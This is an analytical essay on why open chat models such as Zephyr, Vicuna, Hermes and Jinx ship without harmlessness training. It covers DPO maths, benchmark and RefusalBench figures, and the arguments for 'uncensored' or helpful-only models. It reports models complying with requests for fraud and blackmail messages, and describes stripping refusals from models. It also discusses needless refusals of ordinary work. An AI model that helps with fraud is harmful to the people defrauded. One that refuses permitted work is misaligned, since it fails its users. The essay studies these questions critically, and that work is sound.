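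In one of their examples, a user asks when to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 scored a two-sentence answer 3 out of 5 for instruction-following because it lacked detail, and scored two much longer answers 5. GPT-4 was a reasonably good substitute for human judges of quality. On 400 pairs of answers, it agreed with individual student judges about 60 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. Guessing would have produced 33 per cent agreement, since judges could also call a tie.

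DPO needs pairs of answers, so Tunstall and colleagues had to reduce each set of four scored answers to two. According to their paper, they took the answer with the highest average score as the "chosen" one and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". Picking at random, rather than always taking the worst answer, made the pairs more varied and the task harder for the model.

The data the developers used seems to have differed from this description. Argilla, a company that makes tools for checking training data, found that Zephyr's pairs relied on a separate overall score that GPT-4 had given each answer along with a written critique. Some of these scores were plainly wrong, with answers that GPT-4 had criticised harshly scoring 10 out of 10. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. When it rebuilt the pairs from the average ratings, the chosen answer changed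 for about half of the prompts.

This matters for the quality of Zephyr's training data but makes little difference to harm. The prompt for the overall score did not mention harm either. In it, Cui and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well the answer followed the instruction.

### How a harmful answer can become the chosen one

Suppose a user asks for a text message impersonating a bank to trick a relative into sending money. Four models answer, and GPT-4 scores each answer on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The scores here are invented.

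| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a convincing message | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Declines, explains why and offers advice on spotting fraud | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Writes a clumsy message | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Declines in one sentence | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |

The convincing message has the highest average score and becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer is picked at random from the other three, so the pair has a two-in-three chance of training the model to prefer fraud to a refusal. The refusals lose mainly on instruction-following, where UltraFeedback's scoring guide gives 1 to an answer with no alignment to the user's goal and 5 to one that meets all the requirements.

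In practice, GPT-4 might not rate a fraudulent message as helpful, because OpenAI had given it harmlessness training. If it gave the convincing message 1 for helpfulness instead of 5, the message's average would fall to 3.5 and the refusal with advice would become the chosen answer. All four models might also decline, in which case the best refusal would be chosen. UltraFeedback can therefore contain some signal against harm, but only where GPT-4 happened to factor harm into a score meant to measure something else.

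*Helpful or Safe?* (2026), an analysis of the pairs made from UltraFeedback, describes this as a choice of values hidden in the data. When helpfulness and safety conflict, a single label of chosen or rejected has to favour one of them. Cui and colleagues did not report how many prompts involve such a conflict. The share is probably small, given where the prompts came from, and Zephyr's training may have affected its safety more through what it left out than through pairs like the invented one.

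### Direct preference optimisation, step by step

DPO does without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the same quantity that reinforcement learning maximised for InstructGPT:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

As before, r is the reward, π is the model being trained, π₀ is the supervised model, and β is the weight of the penalty for π diverging from π₀.

Imagine that training has found the best possible model, π\*. Moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the result, or π\* would not be the best. This is only true if the quantity above has the same value for every answer to a given prompt. Call that value c(x). Rearranging gives

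r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + c(x)

So the reward for an answer can be read off from how much more probable the best model makes it than the supervised model did. (When Tunstall and colleagues first display this formula they leave out the logarithm, but the objective they train with includes it.)

Calculating c(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is hopeless. Fortunately, the loss for preference data uses only the difference between two rewards:

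−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so c(x) is the same for both and cancels. Substituting the formula for the reward, with the model in training in place of π\*, leaves the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

Training needs only the model being trained and a frozen copy of the supervised model. For each pair of answers, the program computes the probability that each model gives each answer, calculates the loss, and adjusts the weights of the model being trained to reduce it. This saves a great deal of computation because the model doesn't have to write new answers for a reward model to score.

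At the start, the two models are identical. Both log ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Now suppose that after some training the log ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model has become about 7.4 times as likely as the frozen copy to give the chosen answer, and about one-twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. Zephyr's developers set β to 0.1, so

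margin = 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5

σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622

loss = −log 0.622 ≈ 0.474

If the chosen answer was the convincing bank message and the rejected one was a refusal, the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.474 because the model became more likely to help with the fraud.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so both can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls further. This happened with Zephyr. The developers published their training log in the model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta / README.md*. On pairs held back from training, β times the log ratio ended at an average of −4.5 for chosen answers and −8.3 for rejected ones. Dividing by β, which was 0.1, gives log ratios of about −45 and −83. Both kinds of answer had become far less probable than under the supervised model, so probability must have moved to answers outside the pairs. This makes it hard to predict from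 the pairs alone how Zephyr will respond to a harmful request, so someone has to test the model.

The log also shows heavy overfitting. The team trained on the preference data three times. After one pass, the model ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in almost all the training pairs, but in about 78 per cent of held-back pairs. The loss on held-back pairs rose from 0.53 near the end of the first pass to 0.75 after the third, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing. It rose that high because the model had become very confident about the pairs it got wrong. To the team's surprise, the model's scores on chat benchmarks did not suffer, and the three-pass model did best.

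Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours, which a university group or a small company could afford.

### What the benchmarks measured

Tunstall and colleagues relied mainly on two tests of chat ability. MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, arranged in pairs of an opening question and a follow-up. GPT-4 rates every answer from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average rating. AlpacaEval has 805 single questions. GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

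| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7 billion | 6.84 | not listed |
| Zephyr-7B (beta) | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Llama2-Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70 billion | 7.71 | not listed |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.37 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.28 |

The comparison with Llama2-Chat attracted the most attention. Meta had paid for a large amount of human feedback to train that model, which was ten times Zephyr's size, but Zephyr beat it on MT-Bench. Llama2-Chat was ahead by about two points on AlpacaEval, a gap that could be due to chance. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

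The use of GPT-4 as the judge is a reason for caution about Zephyr's results. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it and to favour long answers, even when they may be wrong. GPT-4 had also scored the answers used to train Zephyr, so the same model provided the training ratings and judged the result.

Zephyr also did well on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common false beliefs, scoring 57.4 against 44.9 for Llama2-Chat-70B. But Cui and colleagues had included TruthfulQA's questions among UltraFeedback's prompts, so Zephyr had probably trained on some of them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama2-Chat-70B scored 69.8 and Zephyr 61.4.

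To see which stages mattered, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of DPO, no supervised fine-tuning | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| The same, then supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |

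The model that skipped supervised fine-tuning struggled even with the format of a conversation. Training a model to copy UltraFeedback's best answers lowered its MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores, while DPO on pairs of answers from the same dataset raised MT-Bench by 0.36 points. The team described DPO as a large improvement on both tests, but the AlpacaEval gain was 0.42 points and each score had an uncertainty of about 1.2, so a single pass of DPO may have made no difference on that test. Zephyr had already reached most of its benchmark performance after training on the filtered UltraChat data.

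MT-Bench and AlpacaEval would not reveal that a model lacked harmlessness training, because they contain hardly any harmful requests. MT-Bench tests helpfulness in eight areas: reasoning, roleplay, mathematics, coding, writing, humanities, science and extracting information from text. AlpacaEval's questions are mostly about helpfulness too.

A model that refuses needlessly does lose points. If GPT-4 scored a normal answer 8 and a needless refusal 1, each needless refusal would lower the MT-Bench average by 7/160, or about 0.044 points. Eleven would lower it by 0.48 points, Zephyr's entire lead over Llama2-Chat-70B. Tunstall and colleagues did not count refusals, so this calculation does not explain the actual gap. It does show that developers who tune a model for these benchmarks have a reason to remove refusals, and that doing so would not lower their scores.

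### What the developers said about safety

In the introduction to their paper, Tunstall and colleagues gave the "important caveat" that they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether the model produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice. They explained that distillation can use only the outputs of publicly available models, and that synthetic data for safety is harder to curate. They called safety an important subject for future work.

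This explanation has some merit. To make safety data by distillation, a team needs harmful requests, each paired with a good refusal and a worse answer for contrast. A teacher model trained for harmlessness may produce only stock refusals. UltraFeedback's scoring guide would also have needed a fifth aspect to cover safety.

But Anthropic had already described a way to make such data with a language model in *Constitutional AI*, ten months earlier, and had published a large set of red-teaming prompts. Hugging Face combined the method and the prompts only four months after Zephyr's release. The difficulty was probably enough to keep safety out of a fast, cheap project with a different aim, but not enough to make it impractical.

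Nathan Lambert, one of Zephyr's developers, had written about the wider problem in June 2023 in *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. He observed that people discussed the abilities of open models entirely in terms of helpfulness, and warned that those abilities were outpacing the available safety tools.

In an appendix, the team compared the model before and after DPO on two harmful prompts, a request for insults and a request for a fraudulent text message. After DPO, the model softened the insults to something like constructive criticism. It still wrote the fraudulent message but added a disclaimer. Two prompts are far too few to measure anything, but the softening would fit with GPT-4's scores having slightly favored less harmful responses. The developers said that adding red-teaming examples to the DPO stage would likely improve the model's safety.

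In the model card, the developers warned more directly that Zephyr "is likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so". They added that they had not trained it on human preferences for safety and that, unlike ChatGPT, it had no filter checking its responses. Later tests of Zephyr on harmful requests support this warning.

Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, which appears to be an earlier version of the main card, said the model should be used only for education and research. The main card does not include that restriction. Both versions list the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, so the restriction was only advice.

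### Did removing the "in-built alignment" help?

The developers also wrote in the model card, but not in the paper, that "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets" had improved Zephyr's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful. Their warning about problematic text describes a drawback of this change.

This differs from the paper, which implies that the team had simply not worked on safety. The card suggests that the data already contained some safety behaviour and that the team took it out. Both accounts may be true, since the team could have set out to delete irritating disclaimers, removed refusals along with them, and only later described the result as removing alignment.

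There is little evidence for the claim. The card gives no scores from before and after the removal, and refers readers to the paper for details. In the paper's experiments, the team varied the training stages and the number of passes through the data, but never compared a model trained on the filtered UltraChat with one trained on the unfiltered version. The team's only evidence about the unfiltered data is the remark about capital letters and disclaimers. The card also uses the plural "datasets", but the team described no filtering of UltraFeedback.

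Zephyr's alpha version scored 6.88 on MT-Bench and its beta version 7.34. Removing alignment can't account for the difference, because Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Alpha* makes the same claim about removing it. The alpha version also had one pass of DPO, while the beta version had three.

Even a direct comparison between the full and the filtered UltraChat would not isolate the effect of refusals. The filtered set has corrected capitalisation, fewer disclaimers and 86 per cent fewer conversations, any of which could change the score. To isolate that effect, a developer would have to keep the dataset's size and formatting the same and vary only whether it includes refusals.

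The closest thing to such a test is Hugging Face's own later experiment, which added harmlessness data instead of removing it. In *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), researchers used the method from *Constitutional AI* to have Mistral-7B-Instruct criticize and revise its own answers to Anthropic's published red-teaming prompts. They then trained the Mistral 7B base model on UltraChat and different amounts of the revised answers.

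Adding harmlessness data raised the MT-Bench score after supervised fine-tuning, from about 6.25 to about 6.38 with 15 per cent of the new data, and further as the researchers added more. The scores after DPO varied more, but the researchers found no evidence of a significant loss of helpfulness. They thought the scores probably rose because the new models picked up general skill from answers revised by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a strong model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that harmlessness data itself improves a model, and the gain could hide a small loss of helpfulness.

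The researchers also tested the models on ten red-teaming prompts held out of training. The baseline model, trained without the new data, avoided an undesirable answer on five of them, while the models trained with the data did so on all ten. Adding a system prompt that told the baseline to avoid harmful answers did not help, and it succeeded on only four. Ten prompts allow only a rough comparison, but the baseline had much in common with Zephyr, including the base model, UltraChat data and a DPO stage.

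These results make it unlikely that harmlessness data in itself would have lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score much. Misplaced caution in UltraChat more likely explains what the developers observed. GPT-4 would have marked down a model that discussed its lack of personal experiences when someone asked about cleaning a car. Declining only to help with fraud would hardly ever affect a model's answers on MT-Bench.

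## Why have open developers left harmlessness training out?

Hugging Face said Zephyr lacked safety data mainly because such data is hard to make. Other open developers have defended the omission on principle. Some argue that a model should obey whoever runs it, and others that companies and researchers need a model with no safety rules of its own. Some developers simply added no harmlessness training, while others removed refusals that their models would otherwise have copied from ChatGPT, a step that a shortage of money can't explain.

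### Small budgets and helpfulness benchmarks

In March 2023 researchers from five universities released Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model. They took Meta's base model LLaMA and trained it for a day on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Their announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), put the cost of training at around $300. When GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, Vicuna's total was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's, though the team called this test unscientific. They acknowledged that they had not optimised the model enough "to guarantee safety or mitigate potential toxicity or bias".

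Vicuna's developers could not have afforded the kind of harmlessness training Anthropic had used on that budget. Anthropic's roughly 44,000 red-teaming comparisons would have cost about $4,400 even at ten cents each. Vicuna had no preference training for helpfulness either, so its developers did not save money by cutting harmlessness training alone.

LMSYS expected people to make harmful requests to Vicuna, and used OpenAI's moderation service to filter out inappropriate inputs on its demonstration website. Anyone who downloaded the weights got the model without the filter. LMSYS hoped other researchers would use Vicuna as a starting point for work on its safety.

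The benchmarks of the time gave developers little reason to do harmlessness training. Some of the same researchers went on to create MT-Bench, on which Zephyr later did well. They acknowledged in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that their study emphasised helpfulness and "largely neglects safety". They thought a judge such as GPT-4 could also score honesty and harmlessness if given different instructions.

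Mistral AI also used MT-Bench to advertise a chat model. In September 2023 it released Mistral 7B, the base model for Zephyr, and Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat version trained on public instruction datasets. In its announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company called Instruct a "quick demonstration" of how easily others could fine-tune the base model, and warned that Instruct had no moderation mechanism. The company invited the community to help make the model respect guardrails.

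Mistral AI added that warning to its website only after Paul Röttger, a safety researcher, had asked the new model 178 questions and posted about its answers, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. Röttger's main complaint was that the company had neither published a safety evaluation nor mentioned safety. He thought a well-funded company releasing a model for wide use had a responsibility to be open about safety, especially as it presented the model as an alternative to Meta's Llama 2, which had been developed with safety as a central aim.

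Cost is a much weaker excuse for Mistral AI than for the Vicuna team. Investors valued the company at $260 million, and Röttger had just shown that testing a model on a few hundred harmful requests is cheap. Mistral AI had another motive. 404 Media quoted a post, published with the model, in which the company described community-backed development as the surest way "to fight censorship and bias".

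A developer short of money can still measure how a model responds to harmful requests and publish the result. Hugging Face's later experiment with harmlessness data suggests that harmlessness training was affordable too, so by 2024 cost was no longer a good reason for a company to leave it out.

### "It's my computer"

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), the developer Eric Hartford defended leaving refusals out on purpose. He had published versions of several open chat models, including WizardLM, that refuse far less than the originals. Many open models of the time had picked up refusals because their developers trained them on ChatGPT's answers. Hartford objected that this gave the models OpenAI's values without anyone choosing them. He trained his versions from base models, so they are closer to Zephyr than to models whose refusals someone removed after release.

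Hartford gave four reasons for making such models. People from different cultures, religions and political parties should each have a model that suits them. Refusals obstruct legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. The owner of a computer should decide what it does: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Anyone who wants to add their own safety rules needs to start from a model without any.

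Hartford limited his argument to models that people run for themselves. He considered it plainly good for models in popular public services to resist dangerous questions.

The complaint about fiction is the easiest to accept, since refusing to write a villain protects nobody. Figures on how often models refuse such harmless requests appear later, with the costs of harmlessness training. But needless refusals are a reason to train a model to refuse more accurately, not to leave out the training that would teach it to decline a request for help with a real fraud.

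The argument from culture is similarly incomplete. A single company's answers on religion, sex and politics will not suit everyone, but people disagree much less about whether a model should help someone defraud a pensioner. If every group deserves a model with its own values, developers should make many differently trained models, and most of those would still decline to help with fraud.

Hartford supported his point about ownership by comparing a model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, all of which do what their owners want. The comparison works well for requests that affect only the owner, but badly for requests aimed at someone else, such as the relative who receives a fake message from a bank. That person doesn't own the computer and never agreed to the risk. A chat model can also supply skill that a knife can't, for example by writing a convincing message for a fraudster who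 couldn't write one alone.

Hartford's answer, in a notice on the page for his WizardLM-7B-Uncensored (published under the name Cognitive Computations), is that users are responsible for anything they do with the model, as they would be with a gun or a car. The law treats fraud in much the same way, holding fraudsters responsible whatever tool they used. But punishment comes after the harm, and only if someone identifies the culprit. When people run a model at home, no company has a record of the conversation that could help identify them.

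Hartford asked GPT-4 to argue against his case and published the result as *GPT-4's Rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. GPT-4 replied that he had failed to acknowledge the inherent risk of misuse. Hartford granted that both sides had some validity, then added that his argument was "stronger and, of course, correct".

### Neutral alignment

Nous Research, which develops open models, based a training policy called neutral alignment on the case for user control. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes three chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The team removed refusals from the training data, which encouraged the models to follow system and user instructions "exactly and neutrally". The team contrasted this with commercial models, which may refuse instructions on moral grounds.

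A system prompt is a general instruction that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. Hermes 3 follows it so closely that the largest version, given an empty one, doesn't necessarily behave like a helpful assistant. The person deploying the model can therefore use the prompt to make it stricter or more permissive, and Nous left that decision to them. For example, a company could tell Hermes to decline questions about weapons, and under neutral alignment it would have to obey.

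Teknium and colleagues left harmlessness training out of Hermes because, they argued, language models have "very limited direct agency": a model only produces text and can affect the world only through the systems people build around it. They concluded that guardrails belong in those systems, and that putting them in the model closes off lines of thought in advance.

The premise was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. By February 2026 Nous had released an agent, which Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes as autonomous, running on the user's server and remembering what it learns. An agent can carry out a harmful instruction that a chat model could only write about. Even in 2024, text alone could do harm, since anyone with a phone could send a fraudulent message that a model had written.

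Nous has kept the policy. It announced Hermes 4 in August 2025 as neutrally aligned and "unencumbered by censorship". It also calls the later Hermes 4.3 "neutrally-aligned", but *Introducing Hermes 4.3* says the model is aligned "to the user's values". The two descriptions conflict whenever a request affects someone else. For example, a model that helps a user deceive a relative is siding with the user, so it isn't neutral.

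### What RefusalBench measures

To measure how closely a model follows this policy, Nous built a test called RefusalBench. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, explain that the team first identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse, then wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4 read each answer and decided whether it was a refusal. In 29 of the categories, a model scores for not refusing. In the other three, it scores for refusing:

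- harm to minors
- exploitation and human trafficking
- suicide and self-harm

The published scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 11.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.79 |

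The smallest Hermes 4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 74.3 with reasoning (writing out its thinking before it answers), higher than any model in the table.

Because of the three reversed categories, a model that never refused could not get full marks. If the 166 prompts are spread evenly over the categories, a model gets credit for refusing about 16 of them. A model that always complied would then score about 91, and one that always refused would score about 9. To score 100, a model would have to refuse those 16 and answer the other 150.

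The same assumption allows a rough estimate of how often Hermes 4 refuses. If the 405-billion-parameter version, with reasoning, handled all the reversed prompts as Nous wanted, it complied with about 53 per cent of the other prompts. If it got all the reversed prompts wrong, it complied with about 63 per cent of the others. Either way, it declined more than a third of the requests that Nous wanted it to answer, while GPT-5 declined at least seven in eight.

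Neutral alignment is therefore not pure compliance, either as a goal or in practice. By reversing three categories, Nous made a moral judgement about what a model should do. One of them is self-harm, where the person at risk is usually the user, so Nous doesn't treat the owner's wishes as final even when nobody else is involved. Having made three exceptions, Nous needs a reason other than neutrality for not adding fraud or weapons as a fourth.

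The refusals that remain in Hermes 4 are harder to explain. The team kept a large part of the Hermes 3 data and generated much of the rest with other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1, which also refuse some requests. That data may still contain some refusals, or Hermes may have learned to refuse in base training. Reasoning also makes a large difference, raising the scores of all seven models that Teknium and colleagues tested with and without it. With reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B scored 42.2, almost the same as the largest Hermes 4 without it, so a developer's stated policy doesn't reliably predict a model's score.

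A more basic weakness of RefusalBench as a measure of quality is that it doesn't separate needless refusals from justified ones. Nous chose the categories because leading models refuse them, and in 29 categories every refusal counts as a failure. The score also ignores whether an answer is any good. In the reversed categories, a kind reply that directs a suicidal person to help may not count as a refusal, even though it is a good answer. This could be why gpt-oss-20b scored lower than a model that refused everything would.

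### Guardrails that someone has to switch on

Mistral AI took a position close to Nous's. *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), which announced the company's moderation service that November, called "system level guardrails" critical to protecting the products that other developers build. The service is a separate language model that scores text for various kinds of harmful content. Mistral AI also used it in its own chatbot, Le Chat.

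Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* documentation describes how, as of 2026, a developer who uses the company's models over the internet can attach guardrails to each request. The moderation model then scores the user's message in 11 categories, such as self-harm and criminal activity, and blocks the message if a score passes a threshold. The developer sets the thresholds and can turn a category off by setting its threshold to 1. These guardrails check only what the user writes, but a developer can send the model's answers to the moderation service separately.

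This arrangement lets a company running a service for nurses allow medical questions that a service for children should block, and neither has to retrain a model. But on Mistral's internal tests, the filter's recall ranged from 0.7 to 1.0 depending on the category, so in the worst category it missed about 30 of every 100 texts it should have caught. Harmlessness training in the model would give a second chance to stop those texts.

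The more serious problem is that whoever runs the model decides whether to use guardrails. The operator of a public service has reasons to restrict its users. But someone who runs a model at home is both operator and user, and if they are planning a fraud, they won't install guardrails to stop themselves. Nous's and Mistral's argument for system-level guardrails therefore works for hosted products but largely fails for the local use that Nous recommends for Hermes 4.3.

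Ordinary users are also left less protected. Most people keep the default settings, and someone who downloads a free assistant may not know that its developer left safety to others. If that person becomes suicidal or lets a child use the computer, no one will have added safeguards. Mistral AI said that its 2023 model would need further work before use in products that require moderated answers, but developers are more likely to see such a notice than their customers are.

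The same concern applies to Hartford's models, which are no longer only a hobbyist's experiment. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has funded developers of uncensored models, as 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reported. Hugging Face, which trained Zephyr, still hosts WizardLM-13B-Uncensored in 2026, so its role in this debate is now as much distributor as developer.

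A safer default would leave most of the user's freedom intact. A developer could train the model to decline clearly harmful requests unless the system prompt gives a legitimate reason to answer, or publish a stricter version as the default with a permissive one alongside it. People who object to any refusal could still get what they want, but others would not get a permissive model by accident. This would do little against deliberate misuse, because a malicious user would choose the permissive version.

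### A starting point for other people's rules

Hartford's fourth reason was that developers need a model without safety rules before they can add their own. According to its card, QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, one of his models, was built so that others could add alignment "of any sort" later. Anthropic had done something similar in *Constitutional AI*, which used a helpful-only model to write and revise the answers used to train a harmless one.

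Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for this reason in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*. They consider companies that want a chat model to follow their own safety policy and use a second language model to judge its answers during training. A judge with harmlessness training may apply the policy it learned instead of the one it was given. In one example, the policy allowed general information about dangerous substances if it was easy to find on the web. An ordinary chat model still judged such an answer harmful, while a helpful-only model judged it acceptable.

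To test this more widely, the researchers took from a public dataset 196 pairs of answers in which the more helpful answer was also the harmful one, and asked each model to pick the more helpful answer. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o was right 19 per cent of the time, so it usually picked the harmless answer even though the question was about helpfulness.

The researchers also trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with ordinary training and one helpful-only, on conversations with ChatGPT and on UltraFeedback, the preference data used for Zephyr. For comparison, they removed the ordinary version's refusals after training.

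| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal rate (%) | Picks the more helpful answer (%) | MT-Bench | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.01 | 30.10 | 7.70 | 63.23 |
| Helpful-only from the start | 15.06 | 69.90 | 7.29 | 66.34 |
| Refusals removed afterwards | 21.60 | 52.55 | 6.33 | 23.43 |

The refusal rate combines results from four sets of requests. Two of the sets include safe requests that sound harmful, so some of the refusals were mistakes.

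The helpful-only model was clearly better at this kind of judging, and it lost little general ability. But the test covers only part of the claim. In every pair, the right answer was the harmful one, so a model that ignored all safety policies would do well. A useful judge must also enforce a policy stricter than its own, which these pairs don't test. The researchers found that accuracy rose as refusal rates fell (a correlation of −0.93), as one would expect if the test mostly measures willingness to approve of harmful answers.

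Helpful-only training also made the model less willing to admit ignorance, so the model lost refusals that protected users from false information as well as those that protected others from harm. On a set of difficult factual questions, the ordinary model attempted about 80 per cent and the helpful-only model about 98 per cent. Ko and colleagues concluded that accuracy had not fallen, because both models were right on a little under 5 per cent of the questions they attempted. But wrong answers rose from about 76 per cent of all the questions to about 93 per cent.

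The study also helps to explain Zephyr. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the ordinary model refused about 71 per cent of the test requests. Preference training on unmodified UltraFeedback lowered this to 53 per cent. Among pairs in that data with exactly one refusal, the refusal was the rejected answer more than twice as often as the chosen one. The counts behind this comparison are probably too high, since the automatic classifier marked 42 per cent of the chosen answers as refusals even though most of the requests were ordinary. The measured fall in refusals doesn't depend on that classifier. A developer who uses UltraFeedback unmodified is therefore already training a model to refuse less.

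Companies that need helpful-only models as judges don't need to offer them to the public as assistants. Ko and colleagues say their models are "not intended to function as standalone systems" and should serve as parts of a process that produces safer ones, but Hartford and Nous release theirs as finished chat models. A developer with its own safety policy could also start from a base model, or train on its safety data and the helpfulness data together, as Anthropic and Hugging Face have done.

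### Models for research

Laboratories have the clearest need for helpful-only models, because when a model refuses a request, testers learn little about whether it could have done the task. Laboratories can also use these models to write harmful examples for training a filter, or to judge answers under a trial policy. According to Ko and colleagues, OpenAI has used one to both judge and write answers in its work on rule-based rewards.

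Outside researchers rarely get helpful-only models. To supply them, Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, altered ten open-weight models from the DeepSeek, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families so that they would answer everything. They called Jinx the first helpful-only variant of open-weight models, although Hartford had published helpful-only models two years earlier.

They tested refusals with 100 requests for help with misuse, and abilities with precise instructions, graduate-level science questions and mathematics problems. The table gives each score as a percentage, before and after the change.

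| Model | Refusal rate | Instructions | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89 → 0 | 70.93 → 69.96 | 66.85 → 62.56 | 87.11 → 80.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86 → 0 | 73.15 → 69.87 | 60.27 → 59.10 | 81.64 → 81.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 0 | 71.12 → 68.58 | 57.59 → 51.51 | 75.00 → 63.28 |

Zhao and Dong called the losses minor, which is fair for the 14-billion-parameter model, but the smallest of the three models lost almost 12 points in mathematics, about a sixth of its score. The exact figure is uncertain because the test had only 64 problems. The loss matters for the models' main purpose, because a tester who uses an altered model to measure a dangerous skill may underestimate the original model's ability. Similarly, Ko and colleagues' model with refusals removed afterwards did far worse at school mathematics than their model trained as helpful-only from the start. A version that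 the original developer trained without harmlessness data would be more reliable for measuring abilities than Jinx or a similar copy.

In Zhao and Dong's Jinx results, Qwen3-14B refused 86 per cent of the misuse requests. With reasoning on, it scored 42.2 on Nous's RefusalBench, which implies that it refused at most about two-thirds of the requests there. The tests used different judges, but the gap suggests that many RefusalBench prompts are less plainly harmful than Zhao and Dong's.

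Zhao and Dong defended publishing the models by arguing that current open-weight models were not capable enough to pose significant risks, citing earlier work by OpenAI. They called Jinx a "laboratory toy" and said that nobody should deploy the models in products or give end users access to them. But they published the models on Hugging Face, where this warning does not restrict who can use them.

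The claim of low risk is more plausible for some dangers than for others. A weak model may be of little use for designing a weapon, but writing a blackmail message takes much less capability. In one of Zhao and Dong's own examples, a Jinx model with only 4 billion parameters complied with a request for one.

The claim also covered only the open-weight models available in August 2025. Zhao and Dong said they would keep updating the series as more advanced models appeared, and the weakness of the 2025 models can't justify that plan.

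Controlled access would meet much of the research need. Anthropic may already give outside testers a version of a model without harmlessness training. A laboratory or university could run such a model on its own computers and let approved researchers send it questions. That would be enough to generate training data for filters or to compare the model's answers with those of a safer one. Zhao and Dong also propose studying the model's internal workings, which requires deeper access. Researchers doing that might have to work on the host's machines or sign an agreement before receiving the weights.

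Under such a scheme, a company that decides who may test its own model can turn away critics, and researchers without the right connections may wait months for approval. An independent host would reduce that problem. The case for restricting an altered copy is weaker when the original model's weights are already public, because Zhao and Dong themselves found it "remarkably easy" to break down safety training. But a capable research group could therefore make its own copy and would gain little from a public download, while people without the skill, including some who intend harm, would gain more.

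## How often do these models comply with harmful requests?

In the clearest test of Zephyr-7B, from late 2023, the model gave unsafe answers to 36 of 100 plainly harmful requests. Other open chat models whose developers reported no harmlessness training gave between 1 and 69 unsafe answers. In newer tests, some models with harmlessness training also complied often. These rates depend on which requests the testers chose and how they judged the answers, so rates from different tests are hard to compare.

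### How testers measure compliance

Testers write a fixed set of harmful requests, send each one to the model, and have a person or another model judge the answers. The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model carries out.

Compliance rates depend heavily on which requests are tested. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused 89 per cent of the misuse requests in Zhao and Dong's tests for Jinx, but *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) found that the same model complied with about 40 per cent of a different set.

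The threshold for counting an answer as compliance matters as much. Bugaud had a language model score the harmful guidance in each answer from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 3 or more as compliance. The average compliance rate over seven subjects and five models was 42 per cent. For the same answers, the rate would have been 53 per cent with a threshold of 2 and 14 per cent with a threshold of 4.

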